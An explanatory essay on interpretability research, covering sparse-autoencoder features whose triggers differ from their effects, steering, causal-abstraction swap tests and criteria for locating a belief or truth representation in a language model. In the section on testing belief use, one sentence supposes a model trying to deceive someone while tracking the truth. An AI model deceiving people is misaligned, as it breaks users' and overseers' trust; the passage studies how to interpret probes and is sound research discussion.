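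*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used stricter tests and found more disagreement between what activates a feature and what the feature promotes. A language-model agent could revise its descriptions of a feature for up to ten rounds. To pass, an input description had to predict which texts would activate the feature and which similar texts would not, with at least 80 per cent success on each. Among features with reliable descriptions of both input and output, 70.7 per cent had different meanings for the two. For example, one feature responds to "cat" and "kitten" but promotes "cute" and "lovely".

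The two studies used different samples and standards, so they don't show that disagreement is growing. Liu and colleagues also relied heavily on language models as judges. A second model agreed with 87 per cent of the first one's pass-or-fail decisions about output descriptions, and with 80 per cent of its decisions about how the two ends were related. Two human researchers checked 40 decisions of the second kind; one agreed with 95 per cent and the other with 92.5 per cent. These checks support the scores, but how often two meanings count as different still depends on how finely someone divides meanings, such as whether they treat "cat" and "kitten" as the same.

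Liu and colleagues describe the cat feature by the connection between its trigger and its effect, as a feature that responds to cats by making affectionate words more likely. Calling it "cat" would let us predict only when it will be active, and calling it "cute" would let us predict only what amplifying it will do. Their description treats the feature as a mixed kind, much like a gene.

A feature's effect on a model's output can help reveal which inputs activate it. In some of the autoencoders for Gemma 2, up to 29 per cent of features were "dead", meaning that nothing in a standard collection of texts had activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote about 1,600 prompts for each of 1,850 dead features, based on the words that the feature favoured or suppressed. These prompts activated 62 per cent of the dead features taken from the model's main stream of activity, but only 9 per cent of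 those taken from the smaller networks within its layers. Nearly three-quarters of the successes needed just one word after the marker that opens a text. With so many attempts, some successes may be luck, and trying the same number of unrelated prompts would help show how many. But the result shows that a feature can look dead only because nobody has tried the right input.

### Features that score high on both tests

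Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often one feature has both roles. For each feature, they listed the 20 words its direction most favours. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating words that are also on this list. The output score is, roughly, how much more likely the top word on the list becomes when they amplify the feature after the neutral opening "In my experience,".

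They calculated both scores for 100 features from each layer of two versions of Gemma 2, a total of 2,600 features in the smaller model and 4,200 in the larger. For most features, at least one score was near zero. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third tended to have high output scores. Three features from the smaller model show the difference.

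| Main word on the feature's list | Input score | Output score | Text when researchers amplified the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 0.82 | 0.000005 | No clear effect, then "school" repeated many times |
| Hair | 0 | 0.81 | A fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair |
| Contact | 0.87 | 0.22 | "Lenses" repeated several times |

The third feature is one of the few that score fairly high on both, but even this one mostly produced a word that often follows "contact" rather than "contact" itself.

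The input score counts only triggers that are also among the words the feature promotes, so a feature with a clear trigger can still score low. The cat feature would score zero if its list contained "cute" and "lovely" but not "cat", even though what activates it is easy to describe. The result therefore shows that features seldom detect and promote the same words, though for many features, what they detect and what they promote could each have a clear meaning.

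The output score is still useful for steering a model, which means pushing its text towards a chosen concept. Arad and colleagues report that choosing features by output score made steering two to three times better on a standard benchmark than in earlier published results. When they reran the test without choosing features this way, they got higher scores than those published earlier, 0.293 at one layer and 0.387 at another. Choosing features by output score raised these to 0.546 and 0.470, so on this fairer comparison steering improved by a factor of 1.9 or 1.2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both layers.

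More recent work also finds that a feature's activity is a poor guide to its effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features whose activity best correlates with a behaviour are not the best set for producing it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded how the probabilities of the next word changed. Few features had the same kind of effect each time. Features tied to fixed information, such as facts, had more consistent effects than features involved in context-dependent operations.

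According to *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), a feature can help determine which earlier parts of a text the model draws on without matching any recognisable word in the input or output. Someone who identified features only by the words they match would miss this role.

Interventions can mislead too. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes tests on small artificial networks whose correct features are known in advance. One autoencoder had found a correct direction but with the opposite sign. Turning the feature "on" therefore pushed the output below zero, where the network cuts it off, so the measured effect was zero. An experimenter who didn't know the correct features could have concluded that this one had no role.

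### Swapping parts of a calculation

Researchers can use a stricter test, called causal abstraction, to check whether a network's internal steps correspond to those of a simpler procedure. Geiger and colleagues explain it with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the sum at some internal location, and then adds z. To test this, a researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activity at that location with the activity recorded there during a run on (4, 5, 6). If the location stores x + y, the network will add 9 and 3 and output 12 instead of 6. If the location plays no part, the output will still be 6.

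One swap is not enough to show that the location holds x + y. If it held y + z, the network would add 1 and 11, which also makes 12. A replacement from (4, 5, 9) separates the two hypotheses, because the network would output 9 + 3 = 12 if the location held x + y, and 1 + 14 = 15 if it held y + z. Geiger and colleagues require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs, which means a million pairs for three single-digit numbers.

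This test uses both internal structure and behaviour, because the location's content must depend on x and y and must affect the answer as their sum would. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes a related distinction between an explanation that matches a network's outputs and one that also matches its internal steps. A network that adds y and z first and one that adds x and y first will both answer every sum correctly, so a network's answers alone cannot show which it does.

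Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on networks that judge how two sentences are related, for example that "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". One network, based on Google's language model BERT, got about 88 per cent of new examples right, while another with an older design got only 46 per cent. The simpler procedure was to compare the two sentences phrase by phrase and combine the results. Swaps showed that the BERT network partly followed this procedure and the older one did not, which helps explain the difference in their scores.

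Even in the adding example, a network could pass the test without having added x and y at the chosen location. The location might store the two numbers separately, and the network might add all three numbers later. Swapping the location's contents would replace both x and y, so the output would change exactly as the hypothesis predicts for all million pairs. Passing the test shows only that the location's contents have the same effect on the output as the sum would.

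*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) gives a mathematical account of the choice involved. One kind of abstraction groups states by their effects. If only the sum of two stored numbers matters later, it groups a location storing 4 and 5 with one storing 3 and 6. Another kind groups states by how earlier causes affect them, and it separates these two because they come from different inputs. Similarly, in a ballot, every pattern of votes with the same total gives the same result, but someone studying an advert that may sway only some voters needs to know who voted which way. Identifying a feature by its outputs or by its inputs is a similar choice.

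Researchers also have to think of a procedure before they can test it, and more than one may pass the test. In a real language model, a swap can combine activity from two texts in a way that no actual text would produce, and the model's response may then be weak evidence of how it normally works. The method still provides much better evidence than a probe if researchers report which locations and procedures they tried without success.

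### When a language model counts as believing something

Herrmann and Levinstein propose an explicitly mixed standard for saying that a language model represents a belief. With people, researchers can infer beliefs from choices, such as which of two bets someone takes. Language models cannot collect their winnings, and in 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein thought that the models' behaviour was too limited for this approach. Some models now act as agents, including the one that Liu and colleagues used to plan experiments on features, so there is more behaviour to study. But researchers still have far better access to a model's internal activity than to a person's. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth that meets four conditions, each as a matter of degree:

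1. Accuracy: on questions that the model should be able to answer, what researchers read from the representation is mostly true.
2. Coherence: the readings are consistent with one another, so that a statement and its negation do not both count as true, and rewording a statement makes no difference.
3. Uniformity: the same way of reading the representation works for different subjects, such as cities and arithmetic.
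4. Use: the model relies on the representation, as one would rely on a belief, in producing its text.

A probe can seem accurate without detecting truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements and got impressive results, but their statements contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. A probe that had only learned whether the names in a statement usually go together could fail in this way, because adding "not" leaves the names unchanged.

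| Statement | True? | Do the names go together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | yes | yes |
| Rome is the capital of France | no | no |
| Paris is not the capital of France | no | yes |
| Rome is not the capital of France | yes | no |

This probe would be right about the first two statements and wrong about the other two, so it would score 100 per cent without negations and 50 per cent with them. It would also fail the coherence condition, since it gives the same answer for a statement and its negation. It could still pass the other two conditions, because names are associated in much the same way in geography and in sport, and a model can use these associations to predict text.

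Coherence is not enough to identify a representation of truth either. Collin Burns and colleagues trained probes largely by requiring opposite answers for a statement and its negation. This approach doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. For example, we don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other. However, Levinstein and Herrmann changed how negations were worded and found that these probes also failed. They argue that many things besides truth are consistent in this way, such as what most people in the West believe.

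Some evidence suggests that real models do not represent truth uniformly. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities could differ between positive and negative wording. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence and expect better methods to find more uniformity. They require uniformity mainly for a practical reason, which is that a probe trained on cities doesn't help with medicine if the model represents truth differently there.

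That makes uniformity a questionable part of the standard. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model which tracked truth differently in different domains would in some sense have beliefs, though no single representation of them. A person's brain might store beliefs about sums and beliefs about cities in different ways, and we would still say the person believed both. Uniformity seems to make beliefs easier to find, but it has less to do with what a belief is than the other three conditions do.

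Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing it and checking how the model's answers change. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If changing the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false switches the model's answer from the umbrella to the newspaper, that is evidence that the model was using the representation. This test is harder to interpret than the one with "People are", because the right result depends on what the model is trying to do. A model trying to deceive someone also needs to keep track of the truth, so changing true to false might make its answers more honest. A researcher who looked only for worse answers would misread that result.

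A representation that met all four conditions might still not represent truth. It might instead track what most people accept, because such a representation would also be accurate about settled facts, largely coherent, and useful for predicting text on any subject. A sample of statements that are both true and widely accepted fits either category, which is the same qua problem that arises when someone points at an echidna. To tell the two apart, researchers need statements on which common opinion is wrong.

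*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a truth probe on plain statements and then tested it on statements in chat format. Given one true and one false statement, the probe rated the true one higher 92 per cent of the time in one model and 99 per cent in another. The paper also found that the direction marking false claims believed in a past era was almost at right angles to the direction for truth. This suggests that the probe was not simply detecting what people once believed. The paper notes that it could still be detecting how likely or coherent a statement is.

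Language models seem to meet the condition of coherence only roughly. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they rarely follow the rules of probability exactly, which is unsurprising, since nobody trains them to. But some claims were much more stable than others with similar support inside the model, and under the study's main measure, this stability was associated with more resilient behaviour. A model may therefore come close to believing one claim and fall well short of believing another, even if a probe gives the same reading for both.
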